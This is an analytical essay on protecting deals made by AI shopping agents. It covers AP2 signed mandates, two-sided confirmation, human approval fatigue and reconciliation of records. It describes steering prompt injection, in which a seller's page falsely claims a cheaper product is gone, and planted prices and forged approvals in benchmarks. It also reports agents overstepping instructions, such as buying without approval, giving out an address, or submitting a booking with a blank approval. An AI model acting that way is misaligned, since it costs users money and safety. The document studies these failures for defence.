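The last attack matters most for signed records. Its text makes a claim about the products instead of giving the agent an instruction. For instance, it might say that the cheaper product is no longer available, and the agent then reasons that it should choose the more expensive one. Ben's website could do the same to Ana's agent by falsely claiming that a larger package has replaced his $600 one. The agent would then propose a real package at its real price of $900. Ben would sign the checkout, Ana's side would sign the mandates, and every check would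 pass.

Louck and colleagues designed extra checks that compare the signed cart with the listing the agent saw. These stopped the altered carts without blocking any legitimate ones. But they rejected none of 68 carts from successful steering attacks, because nothing in those carts was inconsistent.

The steering attack succeeded in 23% to 73% of trials across 17 Google models, and larger models were not reliably safer. It succeeded 41% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, often because Opus 5 checked availability with the seller or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Newer models may resist the attack better, but a protocol that works with any agent can't assume that every user's agent will do so.

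Google's consumer assistant ignored the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same claim on a web page. It never recommended that product when the page lacked the claim. The trials are few, and Louck and colleagues had refined the wording of their attacks against undefended agents, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary sellers would succeed. But the difference between the page with the claim and the one without it is hard to attribute to chance.

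AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection, in which outside text manipulates a model, is "infeasible". The protocol instead relies on the conditions in the mandates to limit the damage. When Louck and colleagues applied an approved-payee list and a price ceiling to the results of related attacks, the list blocked all 634 payments to the wrong recipient and the ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. Neither caught extra items that left the total unchanged. The sample agent for purchases that a user approves in person had no such conditions.

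To catch steering, Louck and colleagues propose that software ask the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request. This rule flagged all 68 steered carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of more expensive products where the user had set no budget, but none of the eight where the user had set one. So a seller could presumably steer Ana from a $600 package to a $790 one under a budget of $800 without triggering a question. The rule also misses an agent steered towards the cheapest product, and it depends on Ana reading the question before she answers.

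The vendor accepted the payment-details attack as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it. The vendor was still reviewing the steering findings when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Does AP2 stop purchases that nobody approved?

The best-known public criticism of AP2, Luitel's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), calls it "no help when it buys something you didn't approve" in its headline. The article describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects them.

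The article is milder than its headline. Luitel accepts that AP2 meets some of the requirements for connecting such records, but objects that it doesn't settle who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. The AP2 specification does leave those matters out of scope.

The headline is too strong for a shop that uses AP2 properly. Such a shop must have a checkout mandate before it completes a sale, so it should refuse the order if the user has signed nothing that allows a purchase. But the agent in Luitel's example uses permission, possibly weeks old, to access the shopper's account, and a shop that accepts this permission never asks for a mandate. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online sellers are for AI shoppers, also notes that signed mandates are strong evidence of the facts they contain, but that they work only where a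 seller has adopted them and don't show that the cart matched the request.

Neither Google nor the FIDO Alliance seems to have replied to Luitel directly, but AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* addresses both complaints in general terms. It presents the signed checkout mandate as the answer to agents that buy the wrong thing, and describes the records as evidence that helps card networks decide who is responsible. The second claim is easier to support, because the steering tests show that a user can have a valid mandate for a purchase that a seller talked the agent into.

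Luitel proposes an addition that would help with such disputes. The agent's provider would keep the user's original words beside the structured conditions, and the user would approve those conditions before the agent starts. An investigator could then see whether Ana asked for unedited files and, if the software left out that condition, where it was lost.

### What a signed record costs

A computer can calculate a hash and a signature in a fraction of a second. Most of the work is getting people and companies to use the same system. Ana's software and Ben's need the same fields with the same definitions, and there are many competing standards for agent payments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one standard to win, since probably none will. Even a single standard can be hard to follow. According to UCP, AP2's own documents are inconsistent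 about which signature methods a seller may use.

Someone also has to look after the keys. A thief who gets Ben's private key can sign bookings in his name, and if Ben loses the key, he can't sign anything until he gets a new one. To check a booking from last year, Ana needs trustworthy evidence of which key Ben was using then. In Talea's test version, if an agent's own login is unavailable, the software may publish its reply from another account, which is harmless in a test conversation but would be unacceptable for a contract.

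Signed records can also expose private information. If the seller could see Ana's open payment mandate, it would learn her limit. AP2 therefore sends the two mandates to different recipients and requires the agent to reveal only the conditions that each check needs. It also adds random data to private fields before hashing them. Without the random data, someone who saw only the hash could hash likely prices until one matched. On a network like Talea's, deleting a record can't undo a mistake, because others may already have copied the record.

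The evidence is useful only if someone keeps it. Ana would need the offer, the acceptance, the confirmation, and the information that links each key to its owner. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must store these records. She could rely on her app to store them, but she might lose them if she closes her account or the company goes out of business. A copy kept outside the app would also help if she later needs to match the booking against her bank statement.

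This model suits informal deals poorly. Few people would manage keys or fill in a form for the $12 sales typical of Project Deal, and many small sellers take bookings by message and have no software that can check a mandate. There is also little evidence of how AP2 works in practice. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment and had to build their own test system, and the official samples use mock payment providers.

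For a booking like Ana's, a simpler version may be enough. The platform could show both people the same page, save that exact version when each approves it, and email both a copy. They would have to trust the platform to keep honest records, but neither would need a private key. The page would show the travel charge, and both people could see if Ben's approval was missing. Ana might still not notice that the page leaves out the unedited files if she doesn't read it carefully.

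## What happens if both people must confirm?

A shared page of terms protects Ana and Ben only if they read it. *Two-sided confirmation* holds the booking until both approve that page. Of the four safeguards, it has the best chance of stopping an unwanted deal before it binds anyone, since only Ana knows that she wants the unedited files. It also relies the most on human attention, and in experiments people approve a large share of the bad requests agents send them.

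### From proposal to booking

A platform can keep every booking in one of four states:

| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agents have settled on terms, and the platform has saved one record of them with a deadline | Ana or Ben approves or declines, or the deadline passes |
| One side confirmed | One person has approved the record | The other approves or declines, the person who approved withdraws, or the deadline passes |
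| Both confirmed | Ana and Ben have approved the same record | The deal binds, and the software pays the deposit |
| Expired | Someone declined, withdrew or changed the terms, or the deadline passed | The agents can make a new proposal |

A booking moves forward only when Ana or Ben approves it from their own login, and each approval covers one exact version of the terms. If Ben raises the travel charge after Ana approves, the old proposal expires and Ana has to look at the new one.

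The platform's record also determines whether a deal exists, but the wording on the screen still matters. If Ben taps "Confirm" and the screen changes to "Confirmed", he may turn other customers away before Ana has answered. "Waiting for Ana until noon" would be clearer. Ben should also rely only on the platform's message that both sides have confirmed, because an approval he sends a second before noon over a weak signal may arrive too late.

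Requiring two answers will lose some deals that nobody objected to. If Ana and Ben each have a 90% chance of answering in time, independently of each other, the chance that both do is only 81%.

### Deadlines, moving prices and stalling

Agents can settle terms while both people are asleep. A 30-minute deadline to confirm would pass before Ana woke up, leaving her without a photographer. With a week-long deadline, Ben might turn away other customers and end up with no booking for that day. A sensible default would count only the hours when both people are likely to be awake, so that a proposal made on Sunday night expires at noon on Monday.

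Prices can also change overnight. Suppose the florist's agent quotes $600 for roses on Sunday evening, and the wholesale price jumps before the shop opens. If the quote holds until noon, the florist has to cover the increase or refuse to confirm. Florists who keep losing money this way will raise their quotes or allow less time to confirm. If the florist's agent sends a new price instead, the old proposal expires and Ana gets another prompt.

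The record can avoid this by using a rule instead of a fixed price, such as Monday's wholesale price plus $200, up to $640 in total. Ana then approves the maximum, and her budget software reserves $640. This is probably the best choice for prices that change by the minute, such as air fares, because otherwise the price may change again each time Ana reads a prompt.

A person can also stall on purpose. Say Ana confirms at eight in the morning and Ben has until noon. He can spend four hours looking for a customer who will pay $1,100, with Ana's $900 to fall back on. If he finds one, he can let Ana's booking expire, and it will look as if he missed the notification. In finance, this is called a free option, a right to take a deal with no duty to take it and no charge for holding the right. Ana gets the same advantage if Ben confirms first, since she can show his price to other photographers.

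The platform has several ways to make stalling less attractive:

- It can hide whether the other side has confirmed, so Ben doesn't know whether he has a deal to fall back on. Ana's agent might still tell him.
- It can start a shorter clock, perhaps an hour, when one person confirms. This also cuts off people who have good reasons to wait, such as checking with an assistant.
- It can let Ana withdraw until Ben confirms, so he risks losing the job by waiting. The common law generally lets people withdraw an offer before the other side accepts it, so this rule should hold up in court.
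- It can charge a small fee for holding the date and deduct the fee from the final price.

For ordinary services, asking the seller first would probably help. Ben sets the price and knows his schedule, so he can approve a quote that stays open until noon. If Ana approves it by then, the booking is complete. A shop that lists a price and tracks its stock has in effect approved every sale in advance, so only the customer has to confirm at an online checkout.

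### Showing both people the same text

Two confirmations won't catch mismatched terms if each person approves a different text, such as a summary written by their own agent. Fixed code therefore has to build the confirmation screen from the saved record, as AP2's trusted surface does for payments. The agents shouldn't write any of the terms on it.

Ana's screen could still show her own request to her agent, word for word, next to the shared terms. If she asked for "the unedited files as well as the finished pictures" and the record lists only finished pictures, she has a fair chance of spotting the difference. Ben must not see her request, because it also contains her limit.

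European payment law already ties approvals to exact content. Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which the European Commission adopted in 2017 and which has applied since September 2019, requires *dynamic linking* for online payments. If Ana lived in Europe and paid Ben a €300 deposit, it would work like this:

1. Her bank shows her the amount and the payee.
2. She approves, for example with a fingerprint in the bank's app.
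3. The bank's system generates an authentication code that is specific to €300 and to Ben.
4. The bank accepts the code only for that payment. If anyone changes the amount or the payee, the code becomes invalid.

By contrast, a thief could trick Ana into typing a plain one-time code and then use it to pay a different account. Stripe, the payments company behind the Link wallet, uses a similar safeguard for Meta's personal agent, Muse. When Muse buys from a business that doesn't accept Link, the wallet issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase.

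Dynamic linking protects only the amount and the payee, so Ben could still change six hours to four after Ana approves. A booking needs a wider version, with each approval applying to the hash of the whole record. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests approvals that apply to the exact effect of an AI agent's action, and warns that they protect only the effects the system asks about. With simulated approvers, every design that bound approvals this way completed all 97 ordinary tasks and needed an average of only 0.75 prompts per task.

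### Do people notice what is wrong?

Binding an approval to a text prevents later changes, but Ana may not have read the text. Research on online banking gives some reason for optimism. *IntegriScreen* (2020) describes a phone app that supervises what a user enters on another device's screen. Participants filled in ten bank transfers with names, amounts, references and account numbers of 16 to 24 characters, while the researchers simulated 56 attacks on the forms. For most types of attack, the participants and the app together detected more than 90% of attacks. In one type, participants had to notice by themselves that the cursor had jumped to another field, and they did so 93.3% of the time.

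Ana would probably do worse. The participants had the correct details in front of them, an app warned them about several kinds of change, and they filled in only ten forms. Ana has no list of correct details to check her booking against, and if she uses an agent every day, she may see hundreds of approval screens a year.

People quickly start paying less attention to repeated warnings. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reviews an experiment in which brain scans showed a weaker response to a security warning the second time it appeared, and a further drop with each repetition. Someone who learns to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore similar ones elsewhere. Attention recovers after a break. In another study in the review, 53% of participants clicked through the warnings on a banking site and typed in their passwords.

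Besides becoming habituated to warnings, people may misunderstand them. According to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies find that people dismiss security notices more often than they should, and researchers attribute this partly to such misunderstanding. A shorter prompt might help someone who is tired of warnings but not someone who doesn't understand them.

AI agents have made the problem worse by asking for approval so often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with people's files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

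In interviews and observations with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users are often unaware of their own lapses in oversight. So Ana's impression that she reads her prompts carefully is weak evidence that she does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An app that stops asking Ana after ten approvals in a row may therefore be removing the check because she is tired.

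### How many bad requests get through

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the design of a prompt matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent instead builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine until someone compares it with the original instruction. Ana's missing files are the same kind of fault, since the booking looks fine until she compares it with what she asked for.

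Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the original instruction and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
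| The same facts, with one statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The statement of consequences seems to have helped a little beyond that, and people decided faster with it than with the log. But with 20 volunteers per screen, the difference in bad approvals could be chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the bad requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 bad requests with that screen and 7 of 30 with the log.

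I expect people would miss more bad requests in daily life. Volunteers who see a bad request half the time soon learn to be suspicious, but Ana may approve dozens of good purchases before a bad one arrives.

Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that determines an action's consequences from recorded events rather than the agent's own account. On a separate set of scripted tasks, they let it block any action that it classified as a violation or couldn't assess. For one agent, the share of tasks in which an unsafe effect went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Fixed rules evidently work well when someone has written down the restriction in advance.

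Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like Ana. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving everyday matters such as money, messages and private data. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a model reviewed them for another group, and the last group wrote standing rules that allowed a type of action, forbade it, or told the agent to ask.

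About 40% of the overreaching actions went ahead when people had to approve each one, 46% when the model reviewed them, and 60% when people set standing rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people didn't use the extra attention to catch more. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 themselves. Yan compared whole designs, so can't tell which feature caused the difference. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

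### Better prompts

If people tire of prompts, one remedy is to ask fewer, larger questions. Anthropic did this with Plan Mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, where the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent does anything. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that users sometimes tune out repeated requests when a task takes dozens of actions. Anthropic finds that people tend to want to use their judgement on the whole plan, but this preference doesn't show whether they catch more errors that way.

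Ana's plan might be to book a photographer for 14 June for at most $800, with the unedited files included. If she reads it before the search starts, she can think about what is missing. But the plan can't contain Ben's travel charge, because nobody knows it yet, so she still has to look at the final terms.

Anthropic also trains Claude to pause and ask when a request is ambiguous. In its data, Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often, so most of the extra caution comes from the model. These check-ins help when the agent notices that it's unsure, but in a silent failure it doesn't.

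Another remedy is to ask only about differences from the instruction. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that people oversee changes to the terms of delegation instead of approving individual actions. Ana's prompt could then be two lines long:

- You asked for unedited files. The booking does not include them.
- You expected $900 in total. The booking costs $1,050.

This proposal has no measured results. Such a prompt would be quick to read, and ordinary code could produce it for any condition that Ana has entered in a form. But a condition she forgot to enter never shows up as a difference, so an app that skips the prompt whenever everything matches will also skip it for bookings with a forgotten condition. For an event photographer, it seems better to show the differences at the top and the full terms below, and to skip the prompt only for cheap, repeated purchases.

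*Approve What, Exactly?* supports asking for confirmation selectively. In its simulations, each prompt made the approver more likely to accept the next one, and fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were the important ones. The simulations assumed the rate of fatigue, so the result is a useful warning but not an estimate for real people.

The app could also ask Ana what she expects to pay before it shows her the record. If it showed "$1,050" first, she could copy the amount without thinking. If she types 900, the code finds that this doesn't match 1,050 and stops the booking, even if she would have skimmed past the total. The same could work for the date. An open question such as "What should the photographer deliver?" might remind her of the unedited files. None of the experiments above tested this, and people would probably find it tedious when buying groceries.

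### When asking is worth it

A confirmation costs time on every deal and helps only on the bad ones. So it pays to ask a person when:

chance of a bad deal × loss × chance that the person catches it > cost of asking

Suppose 2% of deals are bad in a way a reader could see, each of these costs $60, and a reader catches half of them. Asking Ana to confirm then saves an average of 0.02 × $60 × 0.5 = $0.60 per deal. If confirming takes her 45 seconds and her time is worth $20 an hour, asking her costs $0.25, so it is worthwhile.

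Ben can also read the terms. If he too catches half of the bad deals, and his mistakes are independent of Ana's, he catches half of what she misses, so together they catch 75%.

| Who reads | Bad deals caught | Average saving per deal | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | $0.60 | $0.25 |
| Ana and Ben | 75% | $0.90 | $0.50 |

Ben's reading saves another $0.30 and takes $0.25 of his time, so it is barely worth it. If a bad deal costs $20 instead of $60, Ana's reading saves only $0.20 and isn't worth $0.25 of her time. With these assumptions, it makes sense to ask nobody when the possible loss is below $25, one person between $25 and $50, and both above $50.

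A better screen may be a better investment than a second reader. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 45% of bad requests in a median of 16.3 seconds with the short description, and 76% in 33.2 seconds with the most informative screen. At $20 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 9 cents per request. If each request has a 2% chance of a $60 loss, the higher catch rate saves about 37 cents on average. Real catch rates would probably be lower for both screens, but the savings could shrink somewhat and still exceed the cost.

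The assumption that Ana and Ben can catch the same faults is often false. Only Ana can see that the unedited files are missing, and only Ben knows that he has a wedding on 14 June. If half of the bad deals are visible only to Ana and half only to Ben, each catches 25% of the total. Each check then saves $0.30 for $0.25 of time, so asking Ben is worth as much as asking Ana. But if nearly all the faults are visible only to Ana, Ben's approval adds almost nothing.

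Some faults are invisible to both people. The booking page can't show Ana that her agent revealed her limit, and she is no more likely to notice than the Project Deal participants who got worse prices. These faults shouldn't count towards the 2%.

The rule also leaves out good deals that people refuse by mistake. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers turned down 8% of the good requests with the short description and 14% with the most informative screen. Those figures come from a test full of bad requests, so suppose Ana refuses only one good deal in 20, and a good deal is worth $10 to her. That costs her about $0.49 per deal, more than the $0.35 she gains from asking, net of the cost of her time. A button to query or change a term would avoid much of this loss, because a suspicious reader could get an answer without giving up the deal.

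The calculation also leaves out delay, which can matter more than reading time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that another customer asks Ben for 14 June while he waits overnight for Ana to confirm, and a 10% chance that Ana then turns him down. If the job is worth $500 to him after costs, the wait costs him $2.50 on average, ten times the cost of 45 seconds of reading. Delay would cost much more for a ticket that sells out in minutes.

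Finally, the catch rate depends on how often the app asks. A prompt for a $4 coffee takes a few seconds and may make Ana less careful with the photographer later. European payment rules already let banks skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, as long as they limit either the total or the number of such payments between checks.

### What current agents ask people to approve

Consumer agents from OpenAI and Meta currently ask before every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for each purchase. It launched on 13 November for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, through OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots. Users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT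 Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the wallet to US users on the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, and that purchases still need the user's approval.

Meta applies a similar rule to Muse. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), each purchase needs its own approval even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method. A system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the outside world. When Muse suggests an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios's *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

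These approvals, like spending limits on a card, may come too late for deals made by message. For actions in connected apps, OpenAI lets users deny a request, allow it once, allow low-risk actions from then on, or, for some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. If Ana chose "always allow" for her email and that covered sending messages, her agent could accept Ben's offer in writing without asking her. Her wallet would then ask her to approve a payment she might already owe.

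Muse is meant to check with the user before it sends a message or completes a purchase, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes how this went wrong for Matt Robb, an early user who used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Screenshots he posted appear to show that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup. Robb says he found out only after the buyer had come to his building and waited.

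David Singleton of Meta replied that the company would investigate, and that in similar reports it had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Both accounts could be true, since Robb may have tapped "approve" without realizing that a stranger would come to his home, which would fit the experiments above. The agent may also have overstepped. Either way, a proper two-sided confirmation would have shown Robb the price, address and pickup time on one screen, and the buyer would not have set out until Robb approved.

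Companies expect to ask for approval less often as people get used to agents. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects most agent purchases to involve a human approval at first, and OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman argues that the approval step shouldn't last, because an agent that needs permission for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". She proposes that users instead state in advance when the agent must ask, such as before buying anything non-refundable. This rule works well for a hotel booking, where a refund undoes most of the harm, but less well for Ana, because a refund can't replace her 14 June date.

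## What can be caught after the deal is made?

Some faults happen only after Ana and Ben have approved a deal, such as when Ana's agent paid the deposit twice. Others are already in the deal, but both people miss them because they read too quickly. *Reconciliation* finds such faults by comparing records that different parties kept independently, as a bookkeeper checks a company's accounts against its bank statement. Finding a fault helps only if somebody can still act on it, so the time allowed for cancelling a deal or recovering money matters as much as the comparison.

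### Comparing the records

For a booking like Ana's, reconciliation takes five steps:

1. Software collects Ana's record of the deal, Ben's record, and at least one record that neither agent wrote, such as the bank's list of payments.
2. It pairs the entries that carry the same identifier, such as a booking number or a payment reference.
3. It compares the fields in each pair, such as the date, the price and the status.
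4. It lists the exceptions, which are entries without a partner and pairs whose fields differ.
5. It sends the exceptions to a person, who finds out what happened.

In the phantom agreement, Ana's agent mistook a friendly message for an acceptance, while Ben's agent recorded an enquiry. Suppose the booking platform numbered their conversation 4471 and both apps saved that number.

| Conversation 4471 | Ana's app | Ben's app | Ana's bank |
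|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 June | 14 June | No record |
| Price | $900 | $900 (quoted) | No record |
| Status | Booked | Enquiry | No record |
| Paid to Ben | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The two apps disagree only on the status. If the software runs this check on the evening of the talks, Ana can ask Ben to accept the job or look for someone else. The check has to start from her list of bookings to find the problem. If it starts from Ben's list, it will find nothing wrong, because every booking there is real. The software therefore has to check each list against the other.

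The bank's record added nothing in that case, but it is essential for the double deposit:

| Payment | Ana's app | Ben's app | Ana's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference 81 | $300 paid | $300 received | $300 to Ben |
| Reference 82 | No entry | No entry | $300 to Ben |

The agents' records in the two apps match completely, so comparing them alone would reveal no problem. The second payment appears only in the bank's records. Once a person looks into it, Ben can return the $300 or count it towards the balance.

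Adding other records exposes other faults. If Ana's app keeps a dated history of her limits, software can see that she cut the limit to $800 before her agent agreed to $900. If Ben's app records a total of $1,050 and hers records $900, comparing them also reveals the travel charge. The missing files and a leaked limit would still go unnoticed, since neither creates a mismatch in the records.

An exception also doesn't show who is right. Ana's app may have missed the travel charge, or Ben's may have added it late. Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations sharing a marketplace agree in advance how to read disputed terms, since otherwise each side can claim its own agent acted correctly. If the two sides have a signed record of the terms, it would settle most of these disputes.

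Getting the other side's records is harder than comparing them. Reid and colleagues describe a "broken attribution chain", in which each organisation logs its own agents' actions and nobody can join the logs. They propose a shared system of identities and a log that reveals any later alteration, in which each participant signs the entries for its own agents. Ben's software could still sign an entry for a refund he never sent, and only the bank's record would contradict it.

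### Order, receipt and invoice

Companies have a standard version of this check for purchases, called the *three-way match*. The accounts department compares the purchase order (what the company ordered), the goods receipt (what arrived) and the invoice (what the supplier is charging). It pays only when all three agree.

Suppose Ana's employer orders 20 folding chairs for an event at $40 each:

| | Purchase order | Goods receipt | Invoice |
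|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Price each | $40 | Not recorded | $40 |
| Total | $800 | Not recorded | $800 |

The order and the invoice match, so a two-way check would release $800. The receipt shows that two chairs are missing, and the company can pay $720 or wait for the rest. The receipt is useful because the person who wrote it counted the chairs and had no part in the negotiation. If the purchasing agent filled in all three documents, they would probably match one another no matter what arrived.

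For a photographer's work, somebody has to write the equivalent of a receipt. The venue could confirm that Ben was there for six hours, and the download page could show how many pictures he delivered. Ana would have to judge whether the pictures are good. The match would still stop a $1,050 invoice for a $900 order before she pays the balance, but the event would be over by then, so she and Ben would be arguing about $150 with no chance to renegotiate.

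### Can agents produce records that match?

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, a different team from BazaarBench's) builds a similar check into a test of AI agents. Each simulated person has a private workspace with files, databases and tools that other people's agents can't open. In the 24 bargaining tasks, the agents of a buyer, a seller and a finance approver have to close one sale. The buyer's agent writes a purchase order, the seller's agent records an acceptance, and the approver's agent logs an approval. All three documents must have the same transaction number, item, quantity, unit price and approval number. The benchmark scores the task from the files and logs the agents leave behind, so an agent gets no credit for merely reporting a deal.

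Each task has five versions, one normal and four with an attack, such as a planted price or a forged approval. Across all five versions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68.3% of the bargaining runs, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 63.3%, and Qwen3 32B had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 11.7%. In a set of auction tasks, where the seller's award, the winner's confirmation and both sides' closing records had to agree, completion rates ranged from 1.7% to 55%.

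These figures don't show how often records disagreed, because a run also failed if the agents never reached a deal or used up their 36 turns, and four runs in five included an attack. Across all six kinds of task in the benchmark, which also include travel booking and software work, Opus 4.7 completed 61.3% of the runs without an attack and 46.6% of those with one. Newer models would presumably do better, but it still seems unwise to assume that two agents will leave matching records without outside help.

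Some bad deals also passed the check. A language model judged whether each attack had caused its intended harm, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers fairly well (a kappa of 0.65 on 200 runs). The attack succeeded in 117, or about 15%, of the 757 attacked runs in which the agents completed their task. In one bargaining run, the buyer's agent adopted a planted price and wrote the purchase order for that amount. The task counted as complete because the check compares the documents with one another, without separate evidence of a fair price.

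In a travel task, Opus 4.7 refused a forged approval number and collected fresh consent from the travellers, but then submitted the booking with the approval number left blank. The booking went through. A reconciliation rule can catch that fault by flagging empty fields. To catch the planted price, the software would need information the agents hadn't written, such as a price range set by the buyer.

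The benchmark's checker can also open every workspace, but if Ana and Ben are strangers, Ana's app can't look in Ben's files. Both people would have to share the relevant entries or rely on a platform that already holds them.

### How securities markets check trades

Stock markets have a long-established system for sharing entries. When an investment manager buys a block of shares through a broker, each firm keeps its own record of the trade. *Settlement*, the transfer of the shares to the buyer and the cash to the seller, comes later. In between, the firms complete three steps. Stauffer (2022), in *The Results Are In*, explains the first two, and DTCC's *Trade Affirmations* (2024) the third:

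- *Allocation*: the manager tells the broker how to divide the block among its clients' funds.
- *Confirmation*: the broker sends back a detailed record of the trade, including what it bought, the date and the cost.
- *Affirmation*: the manager, or a bank acting for it, acknowledges that the broker's details agree with its own.

DTCC, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, owns the central institutions that clear and settle US share trades. It also runs a matching service, and both firms send it the details of their trade. If the details agree, the match counts as the affirmation and nobody has to do anything more.

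Firms now have less time for this work. According to a statement by the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, trades used to settle within five business days. The SEC set a standard of three days in 1993, then cut it to two in 2017 and to one from 28 May 2024. Gary Gensler, then its chair, explained the latest cut by saying that "time is money and time is risk". Before a trade settles, either firm may run out of money or the price may move. The SEC also warned that the cut might cause more settlements to fail in the short term, since firms would have less time to correct mistakes.

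The SEC added a same-day affirmation rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Same-day allocation, confirmation, and affirmation*, to make the shorter settlement cycle workable. Brokers must have written agreements with the other parties or written procedures designed to complete allocation, confirmation, and affirmation by the end of the trading day. A broker that relies on procedures must set target times, investigate discrepancies, plan for a slow counterparty, and measure how many trades it completes on time.

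Firms had a long way to go. In December 2023, 69% of trades were affirmed by 9 p.m. on the day of the trade, DTCC's cutoff, according to DTCC (2024). By March 2024 the figure was just under 75%. Most of the later improvement came before the deadline or within days of it, as the figures from DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024) and DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) show:

| | May 2024 | July 2024 | April 2026 |
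|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date | 88.39% | Nearly 95% | 94.80% |
| Failed settlements, trades through the clearing house | 2.00% | 2.12% | 2.14% |
| Failed settlements, other trades through the depository | 2.83% | 3.31% | 3.01% |

DTCC uses May 2024 as its baseline from before the change, but affirmation had already risen by then because firms were preparing. The share of failed settlements has barely moved since, although firms have one less day to fix problems. Earlier affirmation may have made up for the lost day, but these figures can't separate the two effects.

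Trades can still fail to settle after good matching. Swift, which runs a messaging network for banks, analysed settlement messages from January to May 2025. The top three reasons for failed settlements in North America were a lack of securities, problems with instructions, and a lack of cash or credit. Affirmation can expose a wrong instruction, but a seller that doesn't have the shares still can't deliver them. The agent in BazaarBench that promised one tablet to two buyers had the same problem.

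Failures can also involve large sums. Walker (2026), in *US corporate securities settlement failures hit four-year high*, reports that primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve, recorded $136 billion in failed settlements in one week, the second-highest weekly total since 2015. Unlike DTCC's rates, this total can rise simply because dealers trade more.

### From share trades to a photographer

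The timing of affirmation would also work well for deals between AI agents. The firms compare records on the day of the trade, before any money or shares move. A late affirmation costs more to process but doesn't cancel the trade. Ana's and Ben's apps could likewise compare records on the evening of the talks and hold the deposit until the records match.

The benefit of automation carries over too. In January 2024, firms that used DTCC's automatic match affirmed 92% of their trades on time, while managers and custodian banks that affirmed trades themselves affirmed only 51% on time. The second group had reached 88% by July, under pressure from the new deadline. Ana has no regulator or deadline, so if she had to remember to run a check herself, she would probably do it less than 51% of the time. Even professionals are slow to give up manual work. In one survey, 68% of firms still match some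 trades by hand, a year before Europe moves to one-day settlement in October 2027 (Jakubowski, 2026, *DTCC warns of European settlement risks ahead of T+1 transition*).

Much of the rest depends on institutions that private deals lack. Share trades go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and cancels out opposite obligations, so more than 98% of the value never has to change hands. Ana and Ben have no clearing house. A booking platform can do part of a clearing house's job by holding both records and the deposit, but if Ana and Ben made the deal by email, nobody has a complete view of it.

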